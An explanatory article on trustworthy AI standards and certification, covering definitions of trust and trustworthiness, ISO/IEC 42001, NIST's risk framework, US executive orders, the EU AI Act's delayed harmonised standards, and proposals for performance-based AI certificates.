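# Trustworthy AI standards: what certifying performance can and cannot say about trust

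## What trust, trustworthiness and certification mean

Trustworthy AI standards are published specifications of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, must do before other people have good reason to depend on it. The best-known ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards together through committees of experts from national standards bodies. A company can follow a standard on its own, or it can pay an outside firm to check its compliance and issue a certificate. Governments and large customers like certificates because hardly any of them could inspect an AI system themselves. How much a certificate should reassure them depends on what the certifier examined and how one defines trust.

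### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness of a person, or of a public, to depend on something or someone despite the risk of being let down. A patient trusts a surgeon to operate, for example, despite being unconscious during the work and unable to judge it even if awake. Mayer and colleagues proposed a similar, widely used definition in 1995 for relations between people. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) quotes it in a review of these concepts: trust is the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. On Mayer's account, people decide whom to trust by judging ability, benevolence and integrity. The patient thinks that the surgeon is skilled, means well and would admit a mistake.

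The same patient depended in a different way on a bridge while driving to the hospital. Reliance means depending on something to behave predictably, without expecting goodwill or commitment from it. If a bridge collapses, people are angry with the engineers, or with the council that skipped the inspections, because they had been trusting them, mostly without thinking about it. Trust in the bodies that build, use, inspect or regulate a thing is called institutional trust.

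Suppose the hospital uses a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. The radiologist who works with it every day depends on it much as a driver depends on a bridge. It flagged the right things last month, and she expects it to keep doing so. Her patients, who may not know the program exists, depend on her, the hospital that bought it and the company that made it. Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust the program itself. Liebherr and colleagues avoid that dispute by using a minimal definition, in which trust in an AI system is the user's belief that it will behave as expected in a situation with some risk and uncertainty. A driver's belief that a bridge will hold would also fit this definition, so when engineers report that users' "trust" went up, they may well have measured what a philosopher would call reliance.

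Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a person or system that justify depending on it, whether or not anyone trusts it. An excellent surgeon is trustworthy even if nobody will consult her. Liebherr and colleagues call a system trustworthy in a given scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy outright only when it does so in every scenario it was built for. The X-ray program might therefore be trustworthy with adults but not with children, or trustworthy this year but not once the scanner has aged.

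Since trust and trustworthiness can come apart, there are four combinations.

| | The program reads scans well | The program reads scans badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors trust it** | Doctors act on good flags and catch tumours sooner | Over-trust: doctors stop checking and miss tumours |
| **Doctors do not trust it** | Under-trust: doctors ignore or redo its work, and patients lose the benefit | Doctors set it aside, and it does little harm |

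Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. The top-left and bottom-right cells of the table show such matches, though in practice both trust and trustworthiness come in degrees. A program that misses one tumour in twenty deserves some trust, perhaps with a second reader as backup. Liebherr and colleagues associate under-trust with disuse, micromanagement and extra workload, and over-trust with users who drop the supervision that had kept the system safe.

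More trust is therefore not good in itself. If certificates raised everyone's trust in every certified system by the same amount, they would help with the systems in the left-hand column and do harm with those in the right. Trust also changes with experience. In studies that Liebherr and colleagues review, users reacted more strongly to a fall in reliability than to an equal rise, and false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. When users first encounter a system, they have no experience of it, so they rely on prior knowledge, feelings, and who vouches for the system and with what guarantees. Certifiers offer to make up for this lack of experience.

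### Three kinds of standard

The kind of standard determines what a certifier can vouch for. A design standard prescribes the means. For car emissions, it might require a particular type of catalytic converter, and an inspector would only have to look under the car to check it. A performance-based standard sets a result to reach on a stated test and leaves the means open. The European Union's Euro 6 limits, for example, allow a new diesel car to emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre over a prescribed test. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. It would require the carmaker to put someone in charge of emissions, keep records of defects, audit itself and correct the problems it finds, but it would not limit the emissions themselves.

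For AI, design rules are the easiest standards to check, but engineers change their methods so quickly that a prescribed component could be obsolete before the standard is approved. Performance standards cope better with new methods, but they rely almost entirely on the test. Management-system standards fit any organisation and any technology, which probably explains why ISO and IEC had one for AI ready early.

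ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is described by ISO as the first international standard to specify requirements for an "artificial intelligence management system". It is intended for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard that binds the firms certifying to 42001, defines an AI management system as a set of elements of an organisation: policies, objectives, and processes to achieve those objectives in providing, developing or using an AI system (ISO/IEC, 2025). The term therefore does not refer to a piece of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, as listed in the catalogue of Slovenia's standards institute (SIST, 2026). That alone does not make it a harmonised standard, which is one written at the European Commission's request that gives those who meet it a legal presumption of compliance.

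An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lists the organisation's name and sites, the activities, products and services that its management system covers, the edition of the standard, the certifier's name and the expiry date. It also refers to a "statement of applicability", the organisation's own account of which of the standard's controls it applies. It does not show how often any AI system errs, whether the system works equally well for different groups of people, or the results of any tests. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must print on the certificate that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifying management systems, adds that clients may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or let anyone infer that the certifier has certified a product. Both sets of rules appear clause by clause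 in *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist that India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses to vet certifiers.

Companies vary in how accurately they describe their certificates. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, described its certificate as independent validation that it had put in place a framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks, which is about right. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more careful still. Its customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, explains that the certificate covers a list of named services and that customers who build on them do not become certified by association. Salesforce, which sells business software, called its certificate "a big deal for Agentforce customers", referring to its line of AI agents. A certificate's scope can properly name products, since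 it records which ones the management system covers, but a hurried customer could easily think that auditors had tested the agents.

Well-run processes presumably make good products more likely, and auditors must report on whether the management system is capable of producing its expected outcomes. But a certified company could still sell a worse system than a disorganised start-up without a certificate. A buyer who wants to know about the product needs product certification, which falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier to use a 42001 certificate as one input to such a scheme, to avoid repeating checks.

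### How a certificate comes about

Conformity assessment means checking a claim that a standard has been met, and it matters who does the checking. In a self-declaration, the maker checks its own system and announces the result. This is cheap and quick, and the maker knows the system best, but the maker also has the most to gain from a favorable result. A buyer may also do its own check. In third-party assessment, an independent body does the checking, and a certificate, in the strict sense, is that body's written statement that a stated standard was met. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is always third-party, but a company can also follow the standard and declare this itself.

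Certification starts with a standard precise enough for two competent assessors to reach the same verdict, which can take years to develop. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), draws on interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. CDEI found that in sector after sector, certification had been among the last parts of the system to mature, because principles, standards and assessment techniques had to be there first. It doubted that voluntary AI schemes were developed enough to communicate trust. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval at the time.

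A test method comes next. For the X-ray program, somebody has to decide which images to use, which patients and scanners they should come from, who determines the right answer for each, and how many misses are too many. For a management system, the method is a two-stage audit, roughly a review of documents and readiness and then a check of whether staff do what the documents require. Auditors look at a sample. They must tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty, and their report must include a disclaimer saying the same. The client may withhold confidential material, including source code and raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit adequately without that material, and must not go ahead if it cannot.

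The assessor is a certification body, usually a company working for a fee. ISO/IEC forbid it from advising the same client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out the client's internal audits. Its auditors must have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and a year's experience with AI. The people who decide on the certificate must be different from those who did the audit.

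Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial. Most countries have one accreditation body, such as NABCB in India and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* advertises BSI as the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for this standard. Anthropic and AWS both hold certificates from an American firm, Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits. That board belongs to the International Accreditation Forum, and AWS tells customers that every country with a member in the forum recognises Schellman's certificates. A customer in Japan who relies on the AWS certificate is therefore also relying on Schellman, the board and the forum.

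If the audit goes well, the certifier issues a certificate with a stated scope and an expiry date, normally three years away. The certifier must confirm a certificate's status to anyone who asks, but it must keep nearly everything else it learned confidential unless the client agrees to disclose it. Outsiders therefore usually see only the certificate, not the findings.

During those three years the certifier carries out narrower surveillance audits at least once a calendar year, with the first within twelve months. A full recertification audit is due before the certificate expires. Between audits, the client must report without delay anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard, such as a change of ownership, key managers or technical staff, scope, or major processes. The rules do not list a new version of an AI model among their examples, although certifiers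 must fit their surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems. If the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to let the auditors in, the certifier must suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months. A client that still does not fix the problems loses the certificate or part of its scope, and must stop advertising the certificate if it is withdrawn.

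A performance-based certificate for an AI product would follow much the same process, with test results in place of audit findings. ISO (2025) lists "greater trust in AIMS certification results" among the benefits of the 42006 rules. This refers to trust in the certificates, and going from that to trust in an AI system takes a further step.

### The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness

*Trustworthiness* (2022), an ISO/IEC vocabulary numbered TS 5723, defines trustworthiness, which all this checking is supposed to establish, as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the two organisations' joint committee for information technology, the wording came from an advisory group in 2019. ISO (2022) still lists the first edition, of July 2022, as the published one. A draft of a broader standard on trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, was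 out for ballot in autumn 2026.

The definition combines social expectations with technical verification. Expectations differ between groups and change after events such as a scandal or a good year. The ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI, as quoted by the software vendor Holistic AI, defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or perceives themselves to be. ISO/IEC explain in a note that verification includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. Another note lists fifteen characteristics that may matter depending on the context, including accountability, accuracy, transparency and usability. Fairness is not listed, but the list is open-ended. Organisations as well as products can be trustworthy in this sense.

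Some expectations are hard to verify, so the two parts of the definition can conflict. In the X-ray case, the hospital's managers may expect speed and the radiologist few false alarms, and a test can measure both. A patient may expect somebody to answer for a missed tumour and to care that it happened. One can find out who is liable, but caring is much harder to verify, and on a strict reading whatever nobody can verify adds nothing to trustworthiness. A system can also pass by meeting low or mistaken expectations, so trustworthy AI would be easy to build for a public that expected very little of it. These problems don't make the definition useless, but they leave whoever writes a particular standard with the hard choices about whose expectations count and what evidence is enough.

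How much can people learn from a certified record of an AI system's results on stated tests about whether to depend on it? How much of what would justify their trust lies outside any such record, in the setting where the system works, events since the test, and the conduct of the people who build, use and inspect it?

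## What governments ask of trustworthy AI, and why

Governments ask for trustworthy AI partly to protect people from harm and partly because they want people to use AI more. President Donald Trump gave the second reason in December 2020, when he signed Executive Order 13960 on AI in federal agencies. He wrote that "the ongoing adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust", and told agencies to buy, build and use AI in ways that foster this trust. The European Commission reasons similarly about the EU's main AI law. Its web page *AI Act* says the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer", and that it and related measures will strengthen "uptake, investment and innovation". When the EU amended the law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators again listed "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI" among its aims.

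The premise is that people will trust AI if companies make it trustworthy, and will use it if they trust it. Both steps can fail. A company could halve the number of tumours its X-ray program misses without patients hearing of it, so someone has to tell them in a way they believe. Governments hope that standards and certificates will do this. People also often use things they don't trust, because an employer installed them or no alternative exists. A patient whose scan goes through the X-ray program didn't choose it. Other people trust a system but don't need it.

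An official who cared only about uptake would be as pleased with over-trust as with calibrated trust, since both get people to use AI. The European texts guard against this by pairing uptake with a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, and the American orders mention civil liberties and privacy. Whether these provisions actually protect people depends on what the rules require companies to show.

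### The United States

Trump's first AI order, Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, directed the government to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies". It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to plan how the government would take part in writing standards for reliable, robust and trustworthy AI. The 2020 order added nine principles for civilian agencies. Their AI had to be lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. The principles did not bind companies and included no test or pass mark.

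Congress then told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST spent 18 months on it with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and published the result in January 2023. In NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a trustworthy system has seven characteristics:

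- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that doesn't do its job is hardly trustworthy, however well its maker explains it. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can make it less fair to small groups. The framework has no rule for how much of one characteristic to give up for another.

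It instead offers a way of working, divided into four functions. Suppose a hospital applies them to the X-ray program. To *govern*, the hospital puts named people in charge, writes policies and decides how much risk it will tolerate. To *map*, it describes where the program will run, who will use it, whom it could harm and how. To *measure*, it tests the program and tracks how often the program errs, and for whom. To *manage*, it uses those findings to decide whether to deploy the program, add a second reader, ask the maker for a fix or switch the program off. The hospital is supposed to keep repeating these functions for as long as it uses the program.

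NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. One hospital could accept a program that misses one tumour in twenty while another insists on no more than one in a hundred, and both could follow the framework faithfully. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. It was still arguably the most practical of the American documents, because it told organisations what steps to take. NIST shares the wider expectation that better risk management will make AI more trustworthy and so build public trust, although it withdrew a separate draft on what makes users trust AI.

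Under President Joe Biden, the government moved some way towards requiring developers to provide evidence about their AI systems. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* after receiving more than 1,400 public comments. The report describes accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information about a system, independent evaluators use it to check the developers' claims, and regulators, courts and customers then impose consequences. It recommended federal guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and compulsory independent evaluation for some high-risk systems. Enacting these recommendations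 would have created something close to a certification regime, but Congress had passed no such law when Biden left office.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and left his own orders of 2019 and 2020 in place. Three days later he signed another, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In June the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change from its 2023 framework. NIST now introduces the framework with a notice that a revision is in progress.

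On the day of the Action Plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers the large language models that agencies buy and sets two principles for them. "Truth-seeking" means that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and should not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as DEI. Trump cited an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. The order directs agencies to write the principles into contracts. A vendor that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model.

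The order contains no test of neutrality. It lets vendors meet the demand for openness by disclosing, for example, the model's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it), its specifications or its evaluations. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025, which mainly lists documents that agencies should obtain and asks for a channel through which users can report bad outputs. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The government largely gets paperwork about how a vendor built and steers its model. A measured score for neutrality would be hard to agree on, because somebody would have to decide which questions are contested and what a neutral answer to each looks like.

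Accuracy, reliability, safety and security recur in American policy throughout these years, but the treatment of bias has changed considerably. In the 2020 order, fairness appeared mainly as a duty to obey civil rights law. In NIST's framework it became one of the seven characteristics, and "harmful bias" there includes a system that works worse for some groups than for others. In the 2025 orders, bias mostly means political slant. Unequal performance and political slant need separate tests, because a model could pass either test and fail the other. An evaluator could check for unequal performance by comparing how often the X-ray program misses tumours in men and in women. Checking for political slant could involve asking a chatbot about abortion or immigration and having people of differing views grade its replies.

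The ISO/IEC definition can accommodate all of this because it refers to "stakeholders' expectations", and a government is a stakeholder whose expectations had changed. A buyer would therefore learn very little from a certificate for "unbiased" AI unless it also included the definition of "unbiased" and the date.

### The European Union: acceptable risk and appropriate accuracy

The European Union started with voluntary ethics guidelines. In April 2019, 52 experts appointed by the Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They set seven requirements. A system should leave people in control, be robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat different groups fairly, and serve the well-being of society and the environment, and somebody should be accountable for it. Companies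 could assess themselves against a checklist.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned much of this into law, including requirements for robustness, data governance, transparency and human oversight. It left environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes of conduct, perhaps because no one could set a limit on how much electricity a trustworthy system may use. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. Most of its requirements apply to the "high-risk" systems in between. The European Commission's examples include programs that score exams, sort CVs or decide who gets a loan, systems that identify people remotely by their faces, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

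Two of the Act's articles deal most directly with how well a high-risk system must work. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against those that remain, and give the customer information and, where appropriate, training. The risk left after these steps, called residual risk, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

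The Act doesn't define "acceptable" risk with a number, and the provider is the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds it has chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. Some legal scholars object that legislators have confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk.

Article 15 covers performance. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lives. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. This gives buyers some information, but the article sets no numerical threshold and lets providers choose the metrics. The Euro 6 rules, by contrast, limit nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre.

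There are decent reasons for the vagueness. The same article covers exam scoring and surgical robots, and no single figure could suit both. The right threshold for a single X-ray program also depends on how it is used. A hospital can accept more misses if a radiologist also reads every scan than if the program clears healthy patients on its own. A stricter limit on misses usually means more false alarms, which send healthy people for biopsies. For a CV-sorting program, it is unclear what a correct answer would be, because employers never find out how the people they rejected would have done.

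Legislators therefore left the details to technical standards, but the standards may not contain the missing numbers either. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, warned that it might not be possible to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They wrote that the standards should mainly ensure that whatever the provider selects is "demonstrably appropriate and effective". A provider would then have to justify its choice with evidence and could not simply pick the most flattering metric, but two competing providers could still justify different numbers.

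### Harmonised standards and outside assessors

Companies can choose how to meet the Act's requirements, but harmonised standards are attractive because of their legal effect. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write one, the organisation's committees draft and adopt it, and the Commission checks whether it covers the intended legal requirements. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the matching parts of the law. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that manufacturers relying on such a standard are "automatically deemed compliant". A provider who doesn't follow the standard has to prove compliance another way, which is riskier and probably more expensive.

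The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard on record-keeping, for example, creates no presumption about accuracy. Each standard must therefore have an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and identifies the requirements it leaves out.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit, the provider checks its own system and declares that it complies. A harmonised standard does not by itself require an outside assessor. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need a "notified body", an assessment firm that a member state has designated for the work. Even then, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may choose to check its own system.

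AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, follows the assessment procedure for that product. The X-ray program would normally need a notified body, because the medical device rules require one for software that helps to diagnose serious disease. Some product laws let a manufacturer who follows harmonised standards skip the outside assessor. The EU's 2026 amendments kept this option, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amendments also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of any outside assessment of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission will delegate that work to notified bodies, and the provider will pay.

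A finished set of standards would make compliance easier to demonstrate, and in some cases outsiders would inspect fewer systems as a result. An applicant turned down by a CV-sorting program would be relying on its maker's own assessment, backed by the threat of fines if an authority later finds fault with it. People who hear that the EU "certifies" high-risk AI may well assume that an outside body has inspected it.

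### The missing standards

Standards take years to write, so the Commission requested them before the law was final. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect, it asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025. These two organisations bring together Europe's national standards bodies, much as ISO and IEC do for the world. The standards were to cover ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

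The committees missed the deadline. The Joint Research Centre had already reported in 2024 that they were struggling to agree even on which new standards to write and what each should cover. The committee in charge had 37 pieces of work under way. Adopting the existing ISO/IEC standards in full would have been quicker, but most of them protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people the AI affects. A bank could competently manage the risk that a biased loan program poses to its reputation and still refuse loans to people who should get them. The researchers singled out ISO/IEC 42001 as not aligned with the Act in objectives and approach, though they thought some of its clauses could be reused.

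The European Commission renewed its request on 23 June 2025 to match the final text of the law. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission acknowledged "significant delays" and set a new deadline of 31 August. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too, according to an updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The Act's duties for the uses in Annex III were to begin on 2 August 2026, and providers would have had to comply without any harmonised standard to follow. The Commission proposed to postpone the duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties had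 been due to begin.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of sixteen and twelve months. The European Union attributed the delays to the "delayed availability of standards" and slow progress in setting up national authorities. A type of system lawfully on the market before those dates can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. The X-ray program has until August 2028, and its current version may not have to comply at all.

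CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. It sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it became a harmonised standard only on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. The standard gives companies their first firm basis to work from, but its scope is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had suggested with the line "This standard changes everything." It mainly serves Article 17 of the Act, which tells providers to have policies, procedures and responsibilities for work such as design, testing and record-keeping. A provider that follows the standard is therefore presumed to be well organised, but its system is not presumed to be accurate.

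In late October 2026, European Parliament researchers still listed the rest as under development. The Commission's request lapses on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it. On 27 November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure the standards are written more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

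CDEI's finding that certification came late in older industries makes this delay less surprising. The EU wrote the principles in 2019, passed the law in 2024 and set a compliance deadline before anybody had agreed on the tests. That order is defensible, since the committees might have been even slower without a deadline. But they agreed on management first, and whatever they agree on first risks becoming the legal meaning of "trustworthy".

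### China and Britain

Other governments have made similar but less detailed demands. China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement leaves open whether these standards would include performance tests at each stage or only procedures.

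Britain, which already had a roadmap for a private AI assurance industry, wants an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checkers will need standards to check against, so if the compact succeeds, it will increase demand for the kind of standards Europe has been waiting for.

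### Process requirements and performance thresholds

These texts use the words "accurate" and "reliable" throughout but rarely specify how accurate or reliable a system must be.

| Demand | What an organisation has to show | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | That it governs, maps, measures and manages its risks, if it chooses to follow the framework | The organisation |
| US order on neutral models | Documents about the model, and acceptance of contract terms | The agency, without a common test |
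| AI Act, Article 9 | A risk management process that ends in acceptable residual risk | Mostly the provider |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | Mostly the provider, with standards to come |
| EN 18286 | A working quality management system | The standard, for the organisation's processes only |

Article 15 comes closest to a performance-based standard, but it lacks a shared test and a shared limit. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described harmonised standards as "performance-based", but in the annex on accuracy it asked for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. Such standards govern how a company arrives at a number and reports it to the public.

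Standards could still set real thresholds. The same annex calls for metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of AI system where these are justified, and the Joint Research Centre mentioned accuracy standards in preparation for computer vision and language processing. Reading chest X-rays seems a promising case because the task is narrow and later scans or biopsies often reveal the right answer, while general-purpose chatbots are a much harder case.

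Process rules apply even to companies whose products no test yet covers, and they require someone to look for problems that a fixed test would miss. They also suit legislators, who can demand accuracy without having to defend a permitted error rate when a patient dies of a missed tumour. But a hospital choosing between two X-ray programs that both comply with the Act will have to work out whether the two makers measured the same thing on similar patients before it can compare the accuracy figures in their instructions.

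## The case for certifying measured performance

A hospital that cannot tell which of two X-ray programs performs better may well buy the cheaper one. Supporters of performance certification see this as the main fault in the market for AI. They argue that companies will not pay for careful work that customers cannot see, so an independent body should measure how well systems perform and certify the ones that do well.

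### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can drive out good products when buyers cannot recognise them. His example was used cars, whose sellers know which ones are "lemons" (American slang for bad cars) while buyers do not. X-ray programs could go the same way. Suppose half the makers are careful and half are careless, with these yearly figures for each program sold:

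| | Worth to the hospital | Cost to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful program** | €100,000 | €80,000 |
| **Careless program** | €40,000 | €30,000 |

If hospitals could tell careful programs from careless ones, they would buy the careful ones for between €80,000 and €100,000, and both sides would gain. But every maker promises accuracy. A hospital that has to guess will pay at most the average value, €70,000. At that price a careful maker loses €10,000 a year, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Hospitals then expect only careless programs, offer no more than €40,000, and end up with the worse software.

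If only careful programs can get a certificate, and it costs the maker €10,000 a year, hospitals will pay up to €100,000 for a certified program. The careful maker's costs come to €90,000 with the fee, so it can sell at a profit again. That profit depends heavily on how strict the test is. If one careless program in five also passed, the average certified program would be worth €90,000, and careful makers could at best break even. If all the careless programs passed, the price would fall back to €70,000 and careful makers would have paid the fee for nothing.

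The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Energy Star label in 1992 to mark products that use little energy. A shopper cannot see how much electricity a fridge will use, so the EPA sets performance-based standards. For years it relied mostly on manufacturers' own reports of the results. In 2010 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, obtained the label for 15 made-up products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The EPA then required independent testing and certification.

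### The Digital Trust Council's proposal

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, Digital Trust Council, July 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI. It cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, but it fits the lemons story, in which investors would reward care but cannot recognise it. Voluntary openness doesn't solve the problem, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk.

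They describe two other gaps besides the market's inability to recognise good systems. First, evaluators mostly test models and their outputs, with benchmarks, for example, and seldom look at how a system affects people once an organisation uses it. Second, nearly all measurement concerns harms to avoid, so nobody has to show that a system does any good. An X-ray program might miss few tumours, work equally well for men and women, and leak no data, yet save no lives because radiologists were already catching the same tumours.

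Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten existing instruments, including NIST's framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none required evidence of benefit. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme for consumers, scored "strong" as a market signal. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "none", which is fair if a signal has to let buyers compare one system with another, but otherwise seems harsh, since Salesforce and others already advertise their 42001 certificates.

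The proposed remedy draws on other sectors. Medicine ranks evidence, from expert opinion up to randomised trials and systematic reviews, and a certifier could likewise accept modest evidence for a basic certificate and require stronger evidence at higher levels. LEED, a rating system for green buildings, awards credit for energy, water, materials and other features, and has four levels of certificate. SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data, spread without being required by law because large customers demanded it from suppliers. An AI certificate on these lines would have several tiers, and the higher ones would require evidence of good outcomes. It would cover deployed systems throughout their lives and come from a body with no conflict of interest with the AI industry.

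Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that this is a job for legislators by arguing that certifiers can start sooner. The EU has since strengthened their argument by postponing its monitoring duties for high-risk systems, which they had expected to apply from August 2026.

Their answer on feasibility is weaker. They argue that leading developers already hold most of the evidence in test results, monitoring logs and incident records. That might be enough for the basic tier, but it won't be enough for the higher ones because, as they admit, nobody has mature measures of benefit. Those higher tiers are what would set the proposal apart from existing schemes. They also concede that a certificate will change little if buyers keep choosing by price, speed or brand.

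### From claim to certificate: a Swiss scheme

Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, describe a more concrete scheme, which academic researchers developed with CertX, a Swiss certification company. They analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and drew from them what is now a list of 139 objectives, with 260 "means of compliance" attached. These are processes an applicant must have, documents it must produce or technical methods it must run. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, worked through part of an earlier version, using a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Put together, the two papers give this route to a certificate:

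1. The applicant states what the system is for and rates its risk as minimal, limited or high. The certifier checks the rating, which determines how rigorous the assessment will be.
2. The applicant describes the conditions in which the system should work. For the skin program these included some electronic noise from the camera and some variation in lighting.
3. The use and the type of model determine which means of compliance suit each objective. One objective is to define performance metrics. Another is to verify the trained model under the stated conditions.
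4. The applicant gathers the evidence. Denzel and colleagues chose accuracy as their main metric, then simulated noise and lighting changes 1,000 times for every test image at each level of disturbance. They also produced maps of the parts of an image that had influenced a classification, so that physicians could see whether the program was looking at the lesion.
5. The certifier assesses the system against the means of compliance and, if satisfied, issues the certificate.

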